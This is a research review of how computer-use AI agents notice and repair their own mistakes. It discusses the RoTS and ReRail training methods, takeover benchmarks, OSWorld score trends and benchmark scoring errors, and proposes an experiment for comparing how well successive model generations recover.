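Human demonstrations are convenient for training because people correct their own mistakes without being asked. But a person who opens the wrong menu usually knows what the right one should contain and leaves at once. An agent may not know this, so it can make mistakes that the demonstrators never made.

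### The objection to staged errors

In 2026, Bu and colleagues argued that staged and human errors differ from the ones agents actually make. The errors in training data were mostly execution mistakes, such as misplaced clicks, which are visible on the next screen. Agents often failed because of poor decisions that became apparent only several steps later.

Hu and colleagues measured the difference by labelling 100 runs each from AgentNet and the GUI-Reflection data. Execution errors made up 84.3% of the mistakes in AgentNet and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, but only 19.1% of root causes in their own collection of failed desktop runs. Errors in AgentNet surfaced within one step, because the model that wrote the reflections compared only neighbouring screens. Hidden errors in the desktop failures took a median of 17 steps to surface, so the GUI-Reflection runs, which averaged 3.8 steps, were too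 short to contain a typical one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the training sets include corrected mistakes, whereas Hu and colleagues labelled only mistakes that made runs fail. Execution errors probably make up well over 19.1% of all the mistakes agents make. The problem of timing is harder to dismiss, because practice with misclicks doesn't teach an agent to trace a wrong number back through 30 steps that looked correct.

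### RoTS: a tree of failures and repairs

Bu and colleagues' method, RoTS (short for Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), lets agents make their own mistakes on live machines and then helps them recover. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task four times. The program joins the runs into a tree, in which each point is a screen and each branch is an action. A model judges which runs succeeded.
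2. On the successful branches, the program looks for a fragile point, where the agent is likely to choose badly next time. It resets the machine, replays the actions up to that point and lets the agent continue. This often produces a new mistake.
3. On the failed branches, a model looks for the step that went wrong. It can compare the run with neighbouring branches that took a different action. It then writes advice for repairing the mistake.
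4. The program restores a state from the failed run, and an agent continues from there with the advice.
5. The program repeats the search for fragile points and the recovery attempts for 32 rounds. This gives 68 runs per task for each agent.

To find fragile points, the program samples several possible next actions at each screen. A model marks them right or wrong, and *r* is now the share it marks right (not the repair rate used elsewhere). The program chooses the point with the highest score:

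f = (1 − r) + c√(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (V + 1))

*V* is the number of times the program has branched out from this point, and *Vₚ* is the same count for the point just before it. The constant *c*, which Bu and colleagues set to 0.25, controls how strongly the program favours points it has rarely tried.

Suppose 6 of 10 sampled clicks are wrong on the screen showing the workbook's tabs, and 5 of 10 on the supplier's search page. The program has tried neither screen, but it has branched out three times from the point before each. The tabs score 0.6 + 0.25√(ln 4) = 0.89 and the search page scores 0.79, so the program starts with the tabs. After two attempts, the tabs' score drops to 0.6 + 0.25√(ln 4 / 3) = 0.77, and the program moves to the search page. The program makes most of its attempts where the agent is weakest, without returning to the same screen every time.

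In one tree, the agent had finished changing a computer's language settings. When the program made it continue, it removed English from the list, although the user had not asked it to. The recovering agent followed advice to restore English and completed the task. This is a more realistic lesson than a missed click, because the agent had to recognise that a valid action had damaged finished work.

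The advice modestly raised the agent's recovery rate on takeover tests, from 42.9% of runs without help to 46.1% with the full method. The method's main strength is that it makes many attempts, since the program can discard the failed ones.

RoTS also discards individual steps that its checking models flag as wrong, even in successful runs. A separate check finds steps in which the agent both names an earlier mistake and plans a correction, and these become the "reflection" data. The training examples leave out the advice, so the new agent has to learn to recognise such mistakes without it. Bu and colleagues put the cost of generating runs for 20,000 tasks at about $48,100.

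### Agents' mistakes compared with human ones

Bu and colleagues compared sources of training data by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four mixtures of 100,000 steps each. Three of the mixtures each included 10,000 reflection steps. The takeover results come from GUI-RobustEval, their test of recovery from inherited mistakes.

| Ordinary steps | Reflection steps | Success after takeover | OSWorld success | OSWorld All-Pass@4 |
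|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (AgentNet) | None | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| Human (AgentNet) | Human (AgentNet) | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| Human (AgentNet) | Agents (RoTS) | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |
| Agents (RoTS) | Agents (RoTS) | 22.1% | 21.4% | 14.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in the reflection steps. Replacing human mistakes with agents' mistakes raised OSWorld success by 2.7 points, or about 10 tasks out of 369, and success after takeover by 8 points. This supports the view that an agent learns more from the kinds of mistakes agents make than from human mistakes.

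However, the two sets differ in other ways, such as how a model wrote the reasoning for each step. The takeover test also favours RoTS, because some of the test cases come from failures by OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS, and related agents supplied mistakes for the training data. The OSWorld results don't have this second problem.

With 800,000 training steps, the larger model, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of OSWorld tasks and passed all four runs on 33.8% of them. OpenCUA-32B scored 34.1% and 15.5% on the same measures. RoTS-32B succeeded in 33.2% of takeovers at depth 5, almost the same as the 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, the model that performed the recoveries in RoTS-32B's training data.

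The training helped with every type of mistake, but success rates stayed low for the hard ones. After useless actions, RoTS-32B succeeded 53.9% of the time, compared with an average of 42.6% for five leading agents. After work on the wrong file, cells or slide, it succeeded 20.9% of the time, compared with their average of 12.7%.

### When reflection becomes a bad habit

Too much practice at recovery can make an agent perform worse than no practice at all. Bu and colleagues kept the total at 100,000 steps and varied the share that consisted of reflection. The success rate on OSWorld was 18.5% with no reflection, 21.4% when it made up 10% of the steps, and 14.8% when it made up 30%.

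Part of the drop could come from training on fewer ordinary steps, although 70,000 remained. More likely, the agent learned to suspect mistakes too often. In a 318-step task, an agent that wrongly suspects one correct step in 20 would interrupt itself about 16 times. Each needless correction takes time and can undo good work.

RoTS itself sometimes did this. When it had to find discounted men's shirts, a page loaded only partly. The agent, which had learned to act on signs of trouble, mistook this for being on the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

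The length of the recoveries also mattered. Bu and colleagues limited how many steps recoveries in the training data could take to finish the task.

| Longest recovery in training | Success after takeover |
|---|---|
| No reflection data | 12.1% |
| 2 steps | 15.5% |
| 5 steps | 20.7% |
| 7 steps | 21.5% |
| No limit | 22.1% |

They conclude that recoveries of moderate length offer the best value. But their takeovers begin at most five steps after the mistake, so the test can't measure the benefit of longer recoveries for errors that stay hidden for 20 steps.

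### ReRail: recoveries with the hints removed

Hu and colleagues built longer training examples of recovery with ReRail, the program that also produced their CUA-Recovery test. ReRail keeps a record of the correct value at every step, so it can find real mistakes and doesn't need planted ones. The training set uses 377 tasks, separate from the 100 in the test.

For each failed run, the program restores the machine at several points after the mistake. The model it will later train, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then tries to finish the task with a hint. For the toner order, the hints might be:

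1. Something went wrong at step 12.
2. At step 12 you opened the 2024 tab, but the task asks for 2025.
3. The wrong number also affected the order quantity and the cost in the budget.

The model gets up to eight tries at each of three hint levels. If all 24 fail, a teacher model gets one try with the most detailed hint. The program keeps the first attempt that passes the task's final check. It then removes the hint from the input and deletes any information in the recovery that came from the hint. Otherwise, the model might learn to mention facts it could not have known.

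In training, the model sees the task and the history containing the mistake, and learns to produce the recovery that followed. It gets no reward for copying the mistake. The finished set has 8,577 recoveries, with runs averaging 60 steps, and 67.5% of them involve more than one application.

The claim that the model learned from its own mistakes needs qualifying. The failures came from six agents, including some stronger than the model, such as GPT 5.5. The project's budget also lists 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so the teacher may have supplied up to 39% of the recoveries.

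The final check can also miss errors. Hu and colleagues tested the checks on candidate tasks by changing intermediate values, for example by moving a date or scaling an amount. In one batch, 36% of these changes altered the final results or stored data without causing any check to fail. The program could still detect these changes by comparing the outcome with the known correct one, and it rejected tasks on which it caught too few changes. But the recoveries only had to pass the final check, so some may still contain a wrong value.

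### What the recoveries taught

Recoveries also contain many ordinary, correct steps, and training on those alone could improve an agent. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The table shows results on takeovers from Qwen's own failures, averaged over depths, and on tasks from a normal start. Odysseys is a set of 200 tasks on live websites.

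| Measure | No extra training | Successful runs | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error awareness after takeover | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Partial score after takeover | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Pass@3 after takeover | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Pass@3 on MyPCBench | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Pass@3 on Odysseys | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries improved awareness by about 15 points, four times as much as training on successes. It also helped more on new tasks. The training tasks combine tasks from MyPCBench, so the rise from 9.2% to 24.5% partly reflects familiarity with those tasks. The control had the same advantage but reached only 13.8%. The gain on Odysseys shows that some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar websites.

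Learning to recover may not explain the whole difference from the control. The recoveries come from runs in which an agent had failed, so they may cover harder parts of the tasks than the successful runs do. The teacher's help may also have made the recoveries better examples of ordinary work.

The gains in full recovery were small. On Qwen's failures, Pass@3 rose from 1.2% to 4.7% when the trained model took over immediately after the mistake. At depth 15 it was 1.8%, and at depths 20 and 25 it stayed at zero. At depth 25, the trained model showed awareness of problems in 29.0% of cases, up from 15.6%, and its partial score, which reflects the requirements it completed, rose from 3.9% to 14.3%.

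The model also took over tasks that other agents had failed. Starting right after Kimi-K3's mistakes, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. This doesn't show that it recovers better in general, because the test contains only mistakes that Kimi-K3 had already failed to repair. From depth 15 onwards, Kimi-K3 did better, sometimes only slightly.

ReRail may be consistent with Bu and colleagues' finding that too much reflection is harmful, even though every one of its training examples contains a mistake. Bu and colleagues counted individual steps in which the agent names an error and plans to fix it. A ReRail recovery may contain only a few such steps, followed by many ordinary ones, so its training data may be closer to the 10% mixture than to the 30% one. This explanation needs testing, because Hu and colleagues did not vary the share of such steps or measure how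 often the trained model suspects errors in correct work.

### Fixing the agent without retraining it

Failed runs can also improve an agent without changing its model. In *Learning from Failure*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find recurring faults in failed runs and write changes to the code around the agent. People lightly checked the changes before use. For example, if an agent often typed into inactive boxes, a change might make the program click a box before typing.

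With these changes, OpenCUA-72B's success rate on OSWorld rose from 42.3% to 48.9%, a gain of about 24 tasks. The method needs no further training and only modestly raises the cost of running the agent. It suits faults that recur in many tasks and have a general remedy. It would help less with a new mistake that the agent has to recognise for itself, such as a wrong year in one workbook.

In *CUADebug* (2026), a model uses tools to inspect the record of an individual failed run, looks for the root cause, and writes guidance for another attempt. This improved success on OSWorld, and repeated rounds of diagnosis brought it close to the level reached with guidance based on human diagnoses. The most complete evidence comes from failures by one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the notes in Reflexion, the guidance comes only after the run has ended.

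## Whether recovery has improved as fast as first-attempt success

In 2024, the best agent completed 12.2% of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Leading agents now complete more than 80%, compared with 72% for people new to the software. It is hard to say how much of this rise comes from agents repairing their mistakes, because takeover tests for agents that work from a screen appeared only in 2026.

### How far first-attempt success has risen

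The table shows some of the steps in the rise on OSWorld.

| Year | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4, reading an accessibility tree | 12.2% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA | 86.2% |

The developers reported the last figure themselves in *Qwen-CUA* (2026). According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of how quickly agents work, several other developers also report scores above the human level. The scores are only roughly comparable, because OSWorld's maintainers have since corrected the test and some evaluations have raised the step limit from 15 to 100.

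Scores on longer tasks started much lower but have also risen quickly. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result on *OSWORLD 2.0*, completing 20.6% of its 108 tasks. By September, the best result was 44.3%, according to a public leaderboard cited by Hu and colleagues. The best partial score rose from 54.8% to 77.7%. If the same agent had both the best completion rate and the best partial score on each date, the average partial score on unfinished tasks rose from about 43% to 60%. That would mean agents got further even when they failed, either because they made fewer mistakes or because they repaired more of them.

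The newest models still do worse than people on unfamiliar systems. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. People needed about 68 steps per task. Of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing an average of 68.5% of tasks across platforms, compared with 77.3% for people. It completed 85.4% of the Linux tasks, more than people did, but only 41.7% of the iOS tasks, of which people completed 75.2%.

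An agent can also score well on short tasks but poorly on longer ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 305 tasks, with an average of nine subgoals per task that must be completed in order. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, which the paper compares with 83.4% on OSWorld. Elsewhere the paper attributes the 83.4% only to "the top Opus model", so the two scores may come from different models. The gap was far larger for the open model MiniMax M3, which scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro.

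### Errors in the scores themselves

Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks and found that 23 of those verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its solution. In the other seven, the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

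Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 failure verdicts on OSWorld and found that 10 (17.5%) were wrong. If the same share applied to an agent scoring 83%, its true success rate would be about 86%. The share may well be larger for strong agents, because they have fewer genuine failures but face the same broken tasks. If so, recent progress on OSWorld would look slower than it is. However, the review covered only failures, so it can't show how many runs were wrongly marked as successes.

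Measured success also depends on the evidence available to the judge. On MyPCBench, the simulated personal computer behind CUA-Recovery, the official score for GPT 5.5 was 45.1%. Hu and colleagues report 85.0% with a judge that could also read terminal output and other records of the agent's actions. Part of the difference arises because the higher score counts success in any of three runs, but screenshots also show little of what an agent does through the terminal.

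### Long tasks and the effort spent on repairs

In the June results for *OSWORLD 2.0*, success rates were much lower on tasks that take a skilled person longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

Raising the step limit from 150 to 300 or 500 did not help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of tasks at each limit. With a limit of 500, it used only 95 steps on average, so it usually stopped long before the limit. In most of those runs, it had either failed to notice that something was wrong or given up on fixing it.

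*OSWORLD 2.0* also sorts the agents' activity into categories, and recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's effort. The researchers suggest that more checking and repair would bring large gains. But the share of effort doesn't measure skill, since an agent can repair a mistake with a single keystroke, and one that makes few mistakes has little to repair. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share on correction but completed only 4.6% of the tasks.

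In one task, an agent had to approve purchase orders while new messages changed the rules, the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept their earlier decisions after the information behind those decisions had changed. More generally, agents that noticed a problem did not reliably change their plans.

Shen and colleagues found similar failures on OS-Omni. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five confirmed travel bookings, but duplicated one and missed one that the user wanted. The agents received only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps, so the earlier transfer or booking could easily have dropped out of view. A list of completed bookings would have revealed both travel mistakes, but the agent had to decide to open it.

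### The case that recovery has kept pace

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave an early argument for this view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). It measured each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR attributed much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

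The tasks were mostly software work, where a failed command often prints an error message, unlike a wrong number in an order form. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that the time-horizon pattern applies only partly to computer use, because some tasks that are quick for people remain very hard for agents.

Another argument is that agents could hardly finish tasks of hundreds of steps without repairing anything. The earlier compounding formula gives a rough estimate of how often they leave mistakes unrepaired. An agent that completes 12.2% of tasks in 15 steps leaves an unrepaired mistake on about 13% of its steps, compared with 0.6% for one that completes 83.5% of tasks in 30 steps. This rate, *p*(1 − *r*), has fallen about twentyfold since 2024. If agents still repaired the same share of their mistakes as in 2024, they would have to make about one-twentieth as many mistakes.

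That is possible, but the step-by-step results from OSWorld-Pro suggest that agents make many missteps without failing the task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 67 steps per task, and about 10% of its steps towards feasible subgoals, or roughly seven per task, made no progress. It still completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. If every such step had ruined its task, it would have completed almost none. Some of these steps were probably harmless, such as opening a menu to see what it contained, so the results are stronger evidence that agents tolerate missteps than that they repair damage.

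Newer Claude models also spend fewer steps on impossible subgoals. OSWorld-Pro includes some of these, for example where a menu lacks the required option. The table shows the average number of steps each model spent on different kinds of subgoal.

| Model | Completed | Feasible but not completed | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
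| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

How quickly models give up on subgoals is one of the few published measures related to recovery that cover successive models from the same developer. Opus 5 gave up on impossible subgoals more than three times as quickly as Opus 4.7. But it also gave up sooner on feasible subgoals, and completed 85.6% of them, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.7. Part of the change may therefore be that Opus 5 quits more readily in general. Opus 5 also shows some sign of better judgement, because Opus 4.7 persisted much longer with impossible subgoals than with feasible ones it failed, and Opus 5 did not.

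### The case that recovery has lagged

The results from Hu and colleagues only partly support the idea that recovery simply follows general ability. If it did, the agents that complete the most tasks from a normal start would also be the best at noticing and repairing inherited mistakes. The table shows each agent's success on MyPCBench within three tries, and then its results on its own failures in CUA-Recovery, averaged here over the six takeover depths.

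| Agent | Success from a normal start (Pass@3) | Error awareness | Success after takeover (Pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 28.5% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 12.7% | 11.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 28.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0.2% |

How often an agent notices inherited errors bears little relation to how often it succeeds from a normal start. Kimi-K3 completes 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its inherited errors at any depth. OpenCUA-72B completes 5.1% but noticed up to 26.1%.

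Completed repairs follow general ability more closely. Kimi-K3 rescued up to 23.1% of its failures, while OpenCUA-72B never rescued more than 0.9%. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.8, which does well from a normal start but succeeds in few takeovers. Some agreement between the two rankings is inevitable, because finishing a task after a takeover requires all the skills that a fresh run does.

Each agent faced its own failures, and a stronger agent's failures may have been harder. One comparison partly avoids this problem by having ReRail-35B-A3B, which Hu and colleagues trained on recoveries, take over Kimi-K3's failures. Right after the mistake, ReRail-35B-A3B noticed 25.0% of the errors, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3, and it stayed ahead up to depth 15. Yet it completes only 24.5% of MyPCBench tasks from a normal start. A model can evidently be much weaker overall and still be better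 at suspecting that earlier work is wrong, although Kimi-K3 had already missed or failed to repair all of these mistakes.

Bu and colleagues gave every agent the same set of faulty states, so their results allow a fairer comparison of rankings.

| Agent | OSWorld, average success | OSWorld, All-Pass@4 | Success after takeover at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoTS-32B | 47.4% | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 41.6% | 22.1% | 32.1% |
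| RoTS-7B | 36.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.2% | 24.5% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 29.4% | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 28.2% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 23.3% |

Agents that do well on OSWorld mostly do well after a takeover too, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which has the lowest OSWorld score in the table, completed more than twice as many takeovers as GUI-Owl-7B.

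The gap between average success and All-Pass@4 also suggests weak recovery. OpenCUA-32B completes 34.1% of tasks on average but only 15.5% in all four runs, so it can do many tasks that it sometimes fails. Reliable recovery would make more of those runs succeed, but making fewer mistakes in the first place would close the gap just as well. The agent is already far more consistent than it would be with the same 34.1% chance on every task, which would let it pass all four runs on only about 1% of them.

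OSWorld-Pro offers a more direct hint that recent gains come from avoiding mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 completed every feasible subgoal in 76.7% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 did so in 77.7%. If each model's rate of unproductive steps held for its whole run, Opus 4.7 took about 19 such steps per task and Opus 4.8 took about seven. Opus 4.8 therefore did about as well with far fewer unproductive steps. This seems to be more because it made fewer mistakes than because it got better at repairing them, although it may also have repaired them sooner, before they could cause further unproductive steps.

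Dong and colleagues found that planning errors and failures to check or respond to results dominated the genuine failures in their review, while misplaced clicks and other execution errors were less common. Agents seem to have improved most on the mistakes that are easiest to see, but a review of failures at one point in time can't show how quickly either kind has declined.

### What the shape of the curve could reveal

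The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here *h* is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes completes 71% of 30-minute tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes.

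This is the compounding formula with minutes instead of steps, so we can't tell from a longer half-life whether an agent makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

The shape of the curve might tell us more. A version with one extra number allows the risk to change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With *k* = 1, this is Ord's model. The risk of failure falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. With a half-life of 60 minutes and *k* = 0.6, an agent completes 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% at *k* = 1, but only 74% of 15-minute tasks, compared with 84%.

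If agents became better at tracing old mistakes, they would gain most on long tasks, where a hidden error has time to surface before the end, and the curve should flatten from one generation to the next. If agents kept making mistakes that caused others, the curve should become steeper. If they only became better at catching misclicks on the next screen, the half-life would grow, but the curve could keep the same shape.

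A flatter curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, because the runs still going well after an hour are mostly on easy ones.

The results of *OSWORLD 2.0* allow a rough check of Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. If the tasks of under 45 minutes average 30 minutes, and an agent completes 22% of them, the model gives it a half-life of about 14 minutes. The agent would then complete less than 1% of tasks at the median length of 96 minutes and, since about 70% of the tasks take more than an hour, less than 10% overall. GPT-5.5 completed 13%, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 14% and 18%, depending on whether it could send actions in batches. Success therefore seems to fall more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts, at least up to the longest tasks, where every agent scored zero.

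But recovery is probably not the main reason the curve looks flat. Of the tasks that people finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. In one booking task, a pop-up kept moving, so the close button had shifted by the time the agent clicked it. A person can easily close such a window, but an agent working from occasional screenshots may miss it every time. Failures like this are unrelated to how long the agent has been working, but they lower the scores on short tasks and so make the whole curve look flatter.

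### Giving the same mistakes to successive models

The evidence doesn't prove whether recovery has improved as fast as first-attempt success, because most of it comes from different models facing different mistakes, or from scores that combine avoiding mistakes with repairing them. Users' impressions of a new model don't settle the question either, because someone who receives a finished budget, for example, seldom knows how many wrong entries the agent corrected.

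Bu and colleagues made a small part of the right comparison when they gave the same faulty states to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 3.0% of takeovers at depth 1 and 1.3% at depth 5. Its successor of similar size, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 38.7% and 25.0%.

Ordinary success also rose steeply. Bu and colleagues list no OSWorld score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but larger models of its generation scored 3.9% and 5.0%, while a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.9%. Recovery therefore appears to have risen at least as fast as ordinary success between these two generations. But the older models could barely operate a computer, so any general improvement would have raised both. The comparison also lacks awareness rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and it doesn't cover the much stronger agents of 2026.

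A proper experiment would give the same set of mistakes to several generations of one developer's models, for example Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. The mistakes should come from many agents and include some that the original agent repaired, so that no model faces only the errors it is worst at. For each mistake, every model would get the same history, tools and step limit, with no warning that the history contains a mistake.

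Each faulty state would also need a correct twin. In the toner task, the model would take over one run after the agent had read 40 from the 2024 tab, and another after the agent had read 60 from the 2025 tab. The twin would show how often the model finishes the rest of the task when there is nothing to repair, and how often it suspects a mistake that isn't there.

Suppose an older model completes 60% of tasks from the correct states and 15% from the faulty ones, so its success rate after a mistake is one-quarter of its rate without one. If a newer model completes 80% and 20%, its takeover score has risen by five points, but the ratio is unchanged, so the gain comes from ordinary skill. If it completes 80% and 40%, the ratio has doubled and recovery has clearly improved. Researchers would have to report visible and hidden mistakes separately, because a model could raise the overall ratio just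 by getting better at recovering from visible mistakes such as misclicks.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible. With 100 mistakes, two versions of each and three runs per version, each model would need 600 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on *OSWORLD 2.0*, so testing a model at that rate would cost around $43,000, or less because each run starts partway through a task. The faulty states would also have to stay private, since a newer model trained on them could repair them from memory.
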